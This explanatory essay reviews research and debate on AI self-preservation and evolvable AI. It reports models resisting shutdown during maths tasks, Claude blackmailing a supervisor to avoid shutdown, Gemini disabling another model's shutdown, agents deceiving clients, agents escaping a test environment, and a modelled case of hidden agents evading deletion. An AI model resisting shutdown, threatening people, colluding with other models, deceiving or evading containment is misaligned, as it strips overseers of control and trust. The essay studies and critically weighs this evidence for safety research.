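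*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, proves that in certain environments the best policy for most reward functions keeps options open, and shutting down usually closes them. For example, suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or carry on and choose among three others. If the four outcomes have different rewards, shutdown gets the highest reward in six of the 24 ways to assign them, so carrying on is best in three quarters of the cases. If carrying on led to 99 outcomes, it would be best in 99% of cases. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result from perfectly optimal agents to many other ways of making decisions.

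This argument relies on counting possible goals, much as the no-free-lunch theorem relies on counting possible fitness functions. It has the same weakness, because developers don't choose goals at random. Developers who reward an agent for stopping on request have deliberately picked one of the six assignments. According to *The Veto Variable*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that even randomly selected desires would only bias an agent toward particular choices, not guarantee them. But he does find a bias toward choices that leave more choices open later.

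Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that an agent can have several goals at once. Survival may help it finish a task but conflict with its goal of respecting what people want, so the argument that it will resist shutdown depends on assumptions about how much weight it gives each goal. A request to shut down is also information, since the person making it may have seen a danger that the agent missed. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when asked. This reply assumes that the agent cares at least a little about what people want. Thorstad thinks that those who expect a catastrophe have to show that the agent wouldn't care.

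Thorstad also criticises a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar that builds on Turner's work. The theorem assumes that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training, so we can't use its training to predict what it will do in new situations. Thorstad replies that current models do generalise, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one either.

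An agent can act as if it values survival without reasoning about it. Thorstad describes a small grid world, used by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, in which an agent collects coins and can press a button to make the game last longer. Ordinary reinforcement learning often produces agents that press the button, because a longer game lets them collect more coins. The agents weren't trained on stories about robots, so imitation can't explain this behaviour. Cullen and colleagues changed the reward so that agents learned to choose short and long games about equally often.

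### How a system's aims can differ from its fitness function

An agent that has learned to press the button may be pursuing coins, a long game or no goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is useful for from what it pursues. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a person designed it to, but it doesn't search for ways to do so, and most image classifiers don't search for anything either.

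A trained network might, however, contain a search that compares possible plans and picks the one that does best by some objective. Hubinger and colleagues call this mesa-optimisation, or learned optimisation. A learned objective then guides the network's actions, while the training program selects the network by a base objective, which in an evolutionary algorithm is the fitness function. People write the fitness function but not the learned objective, and the two can differ.

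Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in a maze, and every door during training is red. The agent may learn to look for doors or for red things, and either aim would earn the same reward. Only a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors would reveal which it learned. An aim to survive could arise in the same way. If every agent that scored well during evolution also stayed switched on, the fitness function could not distinguish an agent that aimed at the score from one that aimed to stay on. To tell them apart, a tester would have to create a situation in which staying on lowers the score.

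A system selected for reproducing doesn't necessarily aim to reproduce. Biological evolution favoured people who passed on their genes, but people generally don't care how common their genes are, and some decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues use this analogy only to illustrate the idea and warn that it wouldn't withstand close scrutiny. They also say that the conditions under which learned optimisers arise are very poorly understood.

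In 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model, which starts from the behaviour that training rewards and asks what motives could have produced it. A motive that leads to rewarded behaviour is more likely to still be there, and to guide the system, once people use it. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three possibilities:

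- A fitness-seeker aims at being selected, or at something close to it, such as reward.
- A schemer tries to get selected because this gives it power to pursue some other long-term goal.
- A kludge is a patchwork of aims that happened to work in training, such as flattering the user.

A fitness-seeker that aims to remain in use has something close to a survival goal. A schemer values survival as a means to other goals, while a kludge might include a habit of avoiding interruptions. All three can behave identically in training, so selection based on that behaviour can't distinguish between them, but they may behave very differently afterwards. Similarly, when an AI system exploits the way it is scored, the exploit alone doesn't reveal the motive. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July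 seemed motivated mainly by finding out how their evaluation's scorer worked.

The follow-up acknowledges that the model leaves out the effect of a system's reflection on its motives, which might matter most.

### Agents that can starve

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language models into a world based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation of agents that compete for food. Agents live on a 30 × 30 grid. Moving uses two units of energy, staying put uses one, and a food source provides 50. An agent that runs out of energy dies. Agents can also share energy, kill others to take theirs, or use 150 units to reproduce. The agents receive these rules but no instruction to survive.

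When food was plentiful, agents based on GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being told to, and their numbers grew exponentially. The population did not evolve, because all the agents had the same model and system prompt, so selection had no differences in either to act on.

In one test, two agents started side by side with 20 units each in a world without food. Killing the other agent could only postpone death, unless help arrived. In another test, an agent had instructions to fetch a treasure within 20 steps. The route was either safe or crossed poison, and the agent was warned that stepping on the poison would soon kill it. The table shows how often agents attacked in the first test and followed the instructions in the second.

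| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Obeyed, safe path | Obeyed, poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

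These percentages are all multiples of one sixth, and the standard deviations Masumori and Ikegami report also fit six trials per condition. If there were six, GPT-4o attacked in five trials by default and in one when the prompt added "You are a player in a simulation game". Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 8% of the time. The poison result is stronger with the models combined. Agents obeyed in 45 of 48 trials on the safe path but only 31 of 48 with poison.

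Masumori and Ikegami call this evidence of genuine survival instincts, but a survival goal should guide choices across situations, and most of these models were inconsistent. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed to stay alive in half of its trials but walked into the poison every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused to enter the poison, but in 83% of its trials with the other agent it gave away energy that it needed. Only GPT-4o protected itself in most trials of both tests. Refusing to enter the poison also doesn't necessarily show a survival goal, since an agent that cares only about the treasure has no reason to go if it expects to die before reaching it.

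Imitation explains the inconsistency better. The prompt gave each agent its age, parent and descendants and requested its "thoughts and feelings", which encourages the model to play a living creature. One agent wrote to its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." Masumori and Ikegami themselves attribute the behaviour to human text, which is full of reasoning about survival. They interpret GPT-4o's lower attack rate in the game condition as a sign that its aggression was real without the game framing. But a model that was imitating a character in both conditions would also attack less when the genre changed to a game.

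### Shutdown in the middle of a maths test

The best-known shutdown tests come from Palisade Research, a non-profit. In its 2026 paper, which Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of trials.

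Nobody had told these models to accept shutdown, and their assigned task was to solve the problems. When the user's instructions said to comply with a shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the instructions told it to comply even if this interfered with its task, and 2% when they gave shutdown priority over any other instruction.

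Google DeepMind researchers suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they repeated an earlier version of the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, running 1,000 trials per condition. They used a stricter measure than Palisade, counting a trial as compliant only if the model's next action was to request another problem, which triggered the shutdown.

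| Condition | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Shutdown interrupts the task | 7% |
| Instructions also say to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instructions say that shutdown comes first, and how to comply | 100% |
| Same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

The measure also counts actions such as trying to save answers first, so the 7% doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of trials. In the last three conditions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 trials each. No failures in 1,000 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, so rare resistance remains possible. The third condition changed two things at once. Its instructions gave shutdown priority, and they also told Gemini to request the next problem, whereas in some earlier trials it had tried to comply by doing nothing.

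Google DeepMind concludes that the original test offers little evidence of a survival drive. The last condition supports this most directly, because the models became indifferent to shutdown once they had finished the maths problems. This would be expected if they avoided shutdown only to complete their task, but not if they valued survival for its own sake. The threat of replacement should also have made a model that was imitating stories about threatened machines more likely to resist shutdown, but it had no visible effect, perhaps because the instructions were so clear.

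One commenter on the post replied that this is still instrumental convergence. On that view, the models recognise that survival would help with the task but give more weight to explicit instructions, and developers can't write an instruction against every harmful method an agent might think of. Another commenter distinguished avoiding shutdown to finish a particular task from a general tendency towards self-preservation, which training on many tasks might produce. The experiment fits the narrower behaviour and provides no evidence of the general tendency. But the narrower behaviour could still be very common, because an agent that works on long tasks nearly always has something left to finish.

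Some models may not have treated the threat as real. In the original condition, Gemini's reasoning included doubts about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in a third of the trials in which it didn't comply. The figure was 89% when the instructions had mentioned shutdown in advance. Google DeepMind didn't test Grok 4, the one model that kept resisting after fairly clear instructions. Thorstad regards the results for the other 12 models as closer to evidence against widespread resistance, but accepts that some future systems will probably resist in some situations.

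### Blackmail and the protection of other models

Ambiguous instructions are a weaker explanation for the behaviour in a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, which Thorstad also describes. Claude read fictional emails which revealed that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic found that explicit instructions against causing harm did not end the blackmail, and that the threat of replacement was sometimes enough to cause it even without a conflict over goals. This suggests that the model's self-preserving behaviour didn't have to serve an assigned task. But secret affairs and deadlines are common in thrillers, so the test is a poor way to distinguish a wish to survive from the imitation Krier describes.

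Newer results also depend heavily on the prompt. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), a Google DeepMind team found that scheming for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts did not stress the importance of the goal. Businesses very rarely include such emphasis in their prompts. The team's finding agrees with the shutdown tests, in which models resisted shutdown for the sake of a task.

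Dawn Song and colleagues at Berkeley and Santa Cruz tested whether models protect each other, and Song told Fortune that their prompts did not stress any goal. Gemini 3 Flash disabled another model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials if the two had a history of good interactions. The model's own survival wasn't at stake, so a drive for self-preservation is an unlikely explanation. The model could be imitating the loyalty between friends that is common in human writing. The history of cooperation could also give it a practical reason to keep its partner available, and the rate alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

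BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown resistance revisited* describes a one-week replication of the Palisade test and of Google DeepMind's clearer instructions. The replication used Palisade's less strict measure and did not vary the shutdown mechanism. The author thinks the most interesting open question is whether resistance returns under higher stakes or a different shutdown mechanism, even with clear instructions. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* instead looks for logical inconsistencies in a model's decisions. Such a test might describe the same software upgrade twice, once with the model as the old version and once as the new one. A model that recommended the upgrade only when it was the new version would be favouring itself, whatever reasons it gave.

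In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Chin (2026) attributes the behaviour in such tests to agents pursuing goals with tools and an understanding of their situation, rather than to a survival instinct. This is the best available explanation for the shutdown tests. It explains the Sugarscape agents' behaviour less well, because they had no goal in the test where they killed each other.

### Experiments that evolve agents over generations

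Very few experiments have evolved language-model agents over generations and measured a harmful trait, and no published one seems to have measured resistance to shutdown in this way. The closest is by Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They put 20 agents in a market where each solved one arithmetic problem per round for 25 rounds. All agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and left the population if its balance fell below zero. A new agent then replaced it, using a mutated copy of the prompt from one of the five most profitable agents. A language model made the mutations without information about what the market rewarded.

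Pilgrim and colleagues ran three conditions ten times each. Two were markets in which every answer earned 100 units. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers carried no penalty, but each token of output cost one unit. The third condition had no money, and every round, mutated copies of randomly chosen agents replaced two random agents.

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
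|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

The first agents lost money in both markets. With 37% accuracy, an agent would lose an average of 215 units per round to fines (0.63 × 500 − 100), and with 309 tokens it lost 209 to charges. Either way, it would typically go bankrupt within about five rounds. In the market that charged for tokens, evolution favoured prompts such as "You are a silent calculator", which stopped the model from writing out its working. In eight of the ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

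Accuracy collapsed even though nobody had rewarded wrong answers. The model needs tokens to do long multiplication, so selecting for short answers also produced more mistakes. Across all agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. This directly demonstrates that selection for a score can spread a trait nobody chose to reward. Resistance to shutdown might spread in the same way among agents selected for finishing tasks.

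The random condition matters because prompts tended to become more elaborate even without selection. Accuracy rose by 29 points in that condition, although with ten runs this could be chance. Selection may therefore not account for the whole 57-point rise in the market with fines. In the other market, accuracy fell under selection instead of rising as it did under random mutation, which is stronger evidence that selection had an effect.

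The silent calculators' behaviour also kept them in the population longer. They had no information about the charges, their balances or bankruptcy, and no memory of earlier rounds. Selection therefore produced survival-like behaviour in language-model agents that could not have been trying to survive the market. Pilgrim and colleagues did not test whether the evolved agents would resist shutdown, and they used one model and one kind of problem.

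*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested deception, though it is less relevant here than it sounds. Agents competed for contracts in 50 fictional business scenarios. Each agent knew its true abilities, but the client saw only its claims. After each session, the agent reviewed it and rewrote its own instructions. Another language model, GPT-4o, picked the winners and counted false claims. The averages below cover the six models tested, none of which had explicit permission to deceive.

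| Measure | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | 6% | 37% |
| Sessions with at least one false claim | 88% | 94% |
| Turns that contained false claims | 48% | 63% |

The agents deceived in most sessions from the start and later did so more often. The experiment can't show that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy, as Ying and colleagues call it, meaning one that rival strategies could not displace once it had become common. There was only one rewrite, and no population in which honest and deceptive agents left different numbers of copies, so strategies never competed over generations. The agents knew that they had to win contracts and could see how they had done, so reasoning about that goal is enough to explain the increase in deception.

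In 2024, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes studied cooperation, not self-preservation, across generations of AI agents. The agents could donate resources to each other, and the more successful half survived to advise the next generation. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those based on GPT-4o. The experiment had no condition that replaced agents at random, and Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that a bias in how the models wrote new strategies could therefore explain such changes without selection.

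*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) predicts that repeated safety tests will select for deceptive agents. Openly unsafe agents fail the test, and safe ones perform worse. Agents that behave well only during the test avoid both problems, so they should spread. Ofria's digital organisms show that this can happen if the hidden behaviour is an advantage outside the test. As evidence, the paper cites an Anthropic study in which models that learned to exploit their rewards also became deceptive in other ways. That study concerned training, so it doesn't show deceptive agents displacing honest ones over generations.

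A small change to the market experiment would test the claim about shutdown. The market could pay only for finished tasks and sometimes interrupt an agent with a request to stop. Researchers could then compare the final agents with agents from a market that paid for stopping on request, and with agents from a population where replacement was random. They would also need to repeat the request when no task was left to finish. If resistance to stopping spread only in the market that paid for finished tasks, selection would be responsible. If the resistance persisted when no task was left, it would be more than a way for the evolved agents to complete their work.

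## Breeding or uncontrolled evolution, the dispute of 2026

In the market experiment, the researchers set the prices, replaced bankrupt agents and could end a run at any time. In 2026, the journal PNAS published a dispute over whether people will keep that much control over AI systems. In April, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in *Evolvable AI* that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. Boudry replied in July that the three had overstated how close the danger is, and they answered him in the same journal.

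### What makes AI evolvable

Müller and colleagues call an AI system evolvable if its components, its learning rules and the conditions of its deployment can themselves evolve. In OneMax, the bit strings evolve, but the program that mutates them and the way it gets onto a computer stay fixed. An evolvable AI could pass on a better method of learning or of getting itself installed. The basic requirements are still multiplication, heredity, variation and selection. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* explains that success in AI could simply mean that people reuse, fine-tune or deploy one version more than another.

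What evolves depends on who does the selecting. The terms "breeder scenario" and "ecosystem scenario" come from the April paper, which counts the evolution of prompts and learning rules as breeding. In the ecosystem scenario, human control erodes, and variants that take resources or get round restrictions spread even if nobody wanted those traits. Müller and colleagues cite Ray's Tierra, in which parasites and cheaters evolved, and regard selfish behaviour as the default in such settings. Tierra was "open" only in that nobody chose which programs survived, since Ray kept them inside a virtual computer.

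Müller and colleagues also expect AI to evolve faster than animals. An animal's offspring don't inherit what it has learned, but an agent can write a new skill into its prompt or weights, and its copies then start with that skill. Users can also combine models by merging them or adding adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. An AI system might even work out what it needs in order to spread and then find code that provides it. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) compares this to bacteria that acquire resistance genes from other lineages. Faster evolution is a prediction, however, and *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reports that most loops in which AI systems improve themselves without human help soon level off.

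The April paper's boldest suggestion is that evolvable AI could become a major transition in evolution, a rare reorganisation of life such as the origin of DNA. Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith made this concept famous in a 1995 book. The paper leaves the question open because people still maintain AI systems and limit how freely those systems can evolve. Open Forum adds that AI's growing complexity and its teams of agents resemble earlier transitions, but that similar trends occur on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution.

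### Whether many breeders amount to blind selection

Boudry and Friederich argued in 2025 that AI systems are domesticated because people decide which ones reproduce. Müller and colleagues object, in a passage that Boudry quotes, that this assumes centralised control. To them the situation looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology", because anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread.

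Boudry answered at length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* and more briefly in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), before condensing his case for PNAS. He points out that nobody ran a central programme for breeding dogs or medieval crops. Thousands of people made their own choices, often without intending to change the breed, which Darwin called unconscious selection. Boudry thinks having many breeders with different tastes makes it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish, just as dog breeds have developed in many directions.

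When many users select agents, the result depends on whether their tastes differ on a given trait. Suppose 1,000 users each choose between two versions of an agent. If half prefer a formal tone and half a chatty one, neither tone spreads. But if 700 prefer an agent that doesn't stop to ask for permission, because it finishes sooner, that trait goes from half of the agents to 70% of them. This can happen without any user wanting agents in general to become harder to supervise. In the experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, a charge for tokens likewise spread inaccuracy that nobody had asked for. Selection by many breeders therefore differs from blind selection, but it can still produce a result that none of them chose.

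Müller and colleagues add that selection continues after release. A company may select for docility, but a platform may then favour versions that hold users' attention or evade filters, and attackers may favour versions that attack well. Boudry accepts this but says people are still doing the breeding, some of them with bad intentions. He compares them to tobacco companies, which designed cigarettes to be addictive. In his view, calling the resulting AI systems selfish is like saying poodle genes manipulate people's fondness for cute animals. His critics welcome that kind of comparison and ask who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis for more THC, the compound that makes users high.

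Boudry's answer identifies who is to blame, but it doesn't make the products safer. Someone who breeds an agent to evade deletion controls its reproduction at first. If the agent later copies itself without permission, it starts with a trait that would otherwise have had to evolve. Boudry himself thinks it plausible that malicious people will eventually release self-replicating AI.

### Selection for intelligence

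Another objection, from Müller and colleagues, is that animal breeders selected for traits that had no effect on human control, so control was never at risk. AI developers select for cognitive ability, the advantage that lets people control animals.

However, breeders also selected for tameness. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, acknowledges that thousands of years of breeding made animals more controllable. So people can select for controllability, but the difficulty for AI developers is selecting for intelligence at the same time. Müller and colleagues say in their July answer that usefulness trades off against controllability. For example, an agent that asks permission before every step is easy to control but saves its owner little time.

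Boudry replies that greater intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. People have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades, and the programs now far outplay grandmasters but are no harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, so getting better at chess wouldn't help it get onto another computer. A coding agent's skills include operating computers and finding security holes. A commenter on Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* cites the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment. The attack is evidence that capable agents can escape containment, but given the motive METR reported, it isn't evidence that they have a drive to survive.

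Boudry's argument is about what AI systems would want, whereas his critics' argument requires only that more capable systems be better at getting round controls. Getting round controls may not require intelligence. In its statement, the institute mentions the rabies virus, which changes the behaviour of mammals although it has no intelligence.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine and the limits of testing

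Müller and colleagues cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents rewrite their own code, as a sign that AI research is "edging closer" to the ecosystem scenario. Boudry replies that its designers chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents reproduce. He borrows a comparison from Anthropic's language model Claude, in which the Darwin Gödel Machine is to Tierra as a corn breeder is to bacteria under an antibiotic.

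Boudry is right that the agents don't control reproduction. But people have handed over much of the variation, and they could hand over more without losing control of selection, as long as the agents couldn't alter their own scores.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, don't defend this example but argue that breeding can go wrong even while people control it, because people will have to evaluate complex systems by their phenotype, meaning their outward behaviour. Such tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Suppose a system does something disastrous in one of every 100,000 tasks. A test of 1,000 tasks has a 1% chance of revealing this, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 300,000 tasks. If the released system performs a million tasks a day, it will fail this way about ten times a day.

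Boudry accepts that this carries some risk but points out that dog breeders have always worked this way. Each dog is different, so a rare fault usually affects one animal, whereas every copy of a model has the same fault. But a developer can run 300,000 tests, which no dog breeder could do. Those tests help only if the system behaves the same way in testing as in use, and Ofria's programs behaved differently when tested.

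Some of Boudry's own evidence has the same limitation. He cites Will Rinehart's argument that competition drives companies toward better alignment, which is based on newer models scoring better on alignment tests. Higher scores are a good sign, but they too measure outward behaviour.

Müller and colleagues also worry about deception, whether it evolved or came from training. An agent that deceives people gains leverage over them, which could help it acquire the ability to replicate with heritable variation. Boudry thinks current models only imitate deception. He adds that how well a deployed model deceives people has no effect on its future spread. This is hard to reconcile with his point in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that companies select against deceptive behaviour by retraining their models. If they remove only the deception they notice, better-hidden deception is more likely to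 reach the next release.

### Who controls copying, variation and selection

Much of the disagreement comes from treating control as a single thing. An AI developer can control copying but not variation, or can lose control of both. Three cases show the difference:

| Case | Who makes copies | Where variation comes from | What decides which variants spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratory | The developer | Engineers, training programs and sometimes the agents | The developer's tests and decisions, under pressure from customers and rivals |
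| Openly released model | Anyone who has the files | Users who fine-tune, merge or rewrite prompts | The separate choices of many users and platforms |
| Self-copying agents | The agents | Copying errors, new memories and the agents' own edits | How many copies each variant makes and how long they last |

Suppose one variant ignores requests to stop and therefore finishes more tasks. In a closed laboratory, a developer who detects the trait can delete every copy or retrain the system. A developer who looks only at finished tasks will keep the variant, but can still reverse that decision later. Competition makes the reversal harder but not impossible.

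The developer of an openly released model can publish a corrected version but can't delete copies on other people's computers. Each user who finds the trait can delete only their own copy. Suppose every user who keeps the variant passes it on to ten new people each month, and nine of them delete it. The number of users who keep it then doubles every month, even though 90% of recipients reject it. People still make every copy, so this isn't yet the ecosystem scenario, but no single person can end the lineage.

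With self-copying agents, the trait can spread even if everyone rejects it and it doesn't help with anyone's tasks. Stopping ends an agent's reproduction, so agents that ignore requests to stop have more time to make copies.

Biologists draw a similar line in experiments. *Fast Phenotypic and Genetic Changes in Life History and Mortality*, which describes a decade of selection on guppies, uses the term artificial selection when the experimenter controls which individuals breed. If the experimenter controls only one environmental factor and the environment determines which individuals breed, the experiment counts as natural selection, even in a laboratory. By this standard, Tierra used natural selection and the Darwin Gödel Machine uses artificial selection. The guppy experiment counted as natural selection, although the researchers removed fish according to size. People who hunt down self-copying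 agents would similarly influence which agents reproduce without being breeders.

Models of AI evolution need to specify whether they describe breeding or uncontrolled evolution. The mathematical model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) generally assumes that AI behaviour adjusts to whichever type grows fastest. This assumption fits self-copying agents best. The paper acknowledges that the organisations that develop and deploy AI may in reality mediate selection, as they do in the closed laboratory.

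### Imperfect containment

Incomplete attempts to stop self-copying agents may make the survivors harder to stop. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research states as a general rule that any imperfect control of reproduction selects most strongly for traits that enable escape from it. Antibiotics have this effect on bacteria, and pesticides on pests.

In a hypothetical population of 10,000 agents, each agent copies itself once a day, so the population would double daily if nobody intervened. Ten agents are hidden, meaning they have a trait that makes them hard to detect. Each day, after the copying, a security team deletes 90% of the ordinary agents but only 20% of the hidden ones. The number of ordinary agents therefore changes by a factor of 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 a day, and the number of hidden ones by a factor of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6.

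| Day | Ordinary agents | Hidden agents | Total | Share that is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,990 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1,998 | 16 | 2,014 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 400 | 26 | 425 | 6% |
| 3 | 80 | 41 | 121 | 34% |
| 4 | 16 | 66 | 82 | 80% |
| 5 | 3 | 105 | 108 | 97% |

By day 4 the team has removed more than 99% of the agents, but most of the remaining 82 are hidden, and by day 15 there are more than 11,000 hidden agents. Without the deletions, the hidden agents would have stayed at 0.1% of the population. This can happen even if the agents have no information about the team, just as Ofria's programs had none about his screen.

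Müller and colleagues say that attempted control has this effect unless it is 100% effective, which is too strong if it means that only perfect control can succeed. If the team could delete 60% of the hidden agents each day, the number of agents would fall by 20% a day until they died out. Vaccinators eradicated smallpox without reaching everyone. Control has to reduce the number of agents of every variant each day, including new variants as they appear. Faster control also helps, because a population that disappears in a week has less time to produce a resistant variant than one that lasts for years.

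Boudry agrees that imperfect containment would select for resistance and that feral AI would be very hard to eliminate. He expects an arms race without a final winner. Computer viruses and the defenses against them have been in such a race for decades without a true catastrophe, and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. Computer viruses offer only limited reassurance, however, because most of them copy themselves without mutating.

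According to The Brighter Side of News, Müller and colleagues give a less comforting example. Cyanobacteria, the first microbes to release large amounts of oxygen, made much of the planet hostile to older forms of life without any intention to harm them. Which comparison fits better depends on whether AI would still need people. As long as people provide the electricity and computers, self-copying AI resembles a parasite, and a variant would harm itself by ruining its hosts. If AI systems could maintain their own hardware, this limit would disappear, and they could compete with people for energy and materials. Boudry notes one exception to his own rule, that humans wiped out several species of large animals, but he expects feral AI would have to compete with domesticated AI that people use against it.

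### From self-copying to evolution

In April, Müller and colleagues said that no known agent could fully replicate itself. In July, they cited experiments in which AI systems had copied themselves, some by exploiting security holes, but said this was "not yet a consequence of evolution".

Computers normally copy files exactly. If an agent makes a thousand perfect copies of itself, they may do a lot of damage, but there is only one variant, and a method that detects one copy should detect all of them. Besides copying, evolution requires heritable differences that affect how many copies each variant leaves over many generations. An agent could introduce these differences by editing its instructions or passing its accumulated memories to each copy. To show that selection was at work, researchers would need a comparison with random replacement, like the one Pilgrim and colleagues made.

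Müller and colleagues regard self-copying as dangerous because it permits a transition to the ecosystem scenario. That is reasonable, since an agent that can't copy itself needs people to copy it. But this argument doesn't establish how soon the transition would come. They warn against confident claims about timing because AI development lacks transparency and may accelerate itself. This uncertainty is also a reason to be cautious about their own claim that evolvable AI may emerge soon.

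Their April paper asked whether AI is approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for hundreds of millions of years, whereas people have always controlled AI. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant a failure of regulation, because scientists already knew how new diseases reach people and stricter rules could have limited those routes. Boudry doubts that anyone could have mapped every route and expects it to be just as hard to predict which feral AI would cause trouble. But a government can restrict self-copying agents without knowing which variant would spread, just as it can restrict markets in live wild animals without knowing which virus will come next.

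### Governing reproduction

Müller and colleagues propose three kinds of intervention. The first limits replication, for example by requiring human approval before an AI system deploys itself or sets itself up on a new computer. The second treats model variants as genetic material, so developers review adapters and merged models and record where they came from. The third changes selection through routine tests that penalise deception. They also recommend licences, staged releases and audits. According to their institute's statement, centralised human control over the reproduction of AI must be "absolute and complete".

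Such control is feasible in a closed laboratory, but openly released models are already on many people's computers. A rule requiring users to register every adapter would miss the ones they make at home. The proposals therefore work best when applied before release or to services that many users share, such as rented computing power.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators also need a way to tell when a system has become evolvable enough to justify these controls. They propose an assessment of five properties:

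- whether the system can create new instances of itself without human help;
- whether its prompts, memories, tools, code or other components persist from one instance to the next;
- whether anything changes those components, such as fine-tuning, merging or self-modification;
- whether rewards, benchmarks, sales, survival or evasion favour some variants over others;
- whether the system has access to browsers, cloud services, robots or other parts of the outside world.

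The Darwin Gödel Machine clearly has the middle three, but its outer program controls reproduction and its agents run in isolation. Tierra's programs have the first four but lack outside access. The list could also help identify systems that nobody built as evolutionary algorithms. An office agent with a lasting memory, a cloud account and permission to edit its own tools might need only the ability to start new instances and some pressure favouring certain instances to have all five.

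For systems with a high potential impact, Rana and Singh would require lineage records, which list the prompts, memories, adapters and merges behind each version. They would also forbid agents from acquiring cloud computing on their own or deploying themselves unsupervised. Developers would have to sign each variant, be able to revoke it, and check before release that the system still accepts shutdown in unfamiliar conditions. But a signature is useful only if the computers that run the agents reject unsigned versions.

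Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but they list prohibitions and requirements without giving numbers for how much variation or persistence is too much. One possible measure, borrowed from epidemiology, is the average number of lasting copies that each agent makes without human approval. A lineage eventually dies out if this number stays below one and can grow if it is above one. Researchers could estimate this number in a sealed test network, but the result would depend on how well that network resembled the internet.

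### Whether precaution settles the matter

Müller and colleagues argue that governments shouldn't wait for certainty. They cite the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. They go further than the declaration by arguing that if the range of expert opinion includes the collapse of society, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome in that range. As evidence of expert concern, they cite Hendrycks and themselves, which is much weaker evidence than a survey of researchers would be.

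Boudry objects that the precautionary principle covers the dangers of a technology but not the benefits lost by restricting it. He blames excessive caution about nuclear power for tens of thousands of premature deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. His criticism applies to the stronger version of the principle. The Rio wording requires measures to be cost-effective, which leaves room for comparing risks and benefits. Boudry also mentions that Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the principle, would make an exception for catastrophic and irreversible risks.

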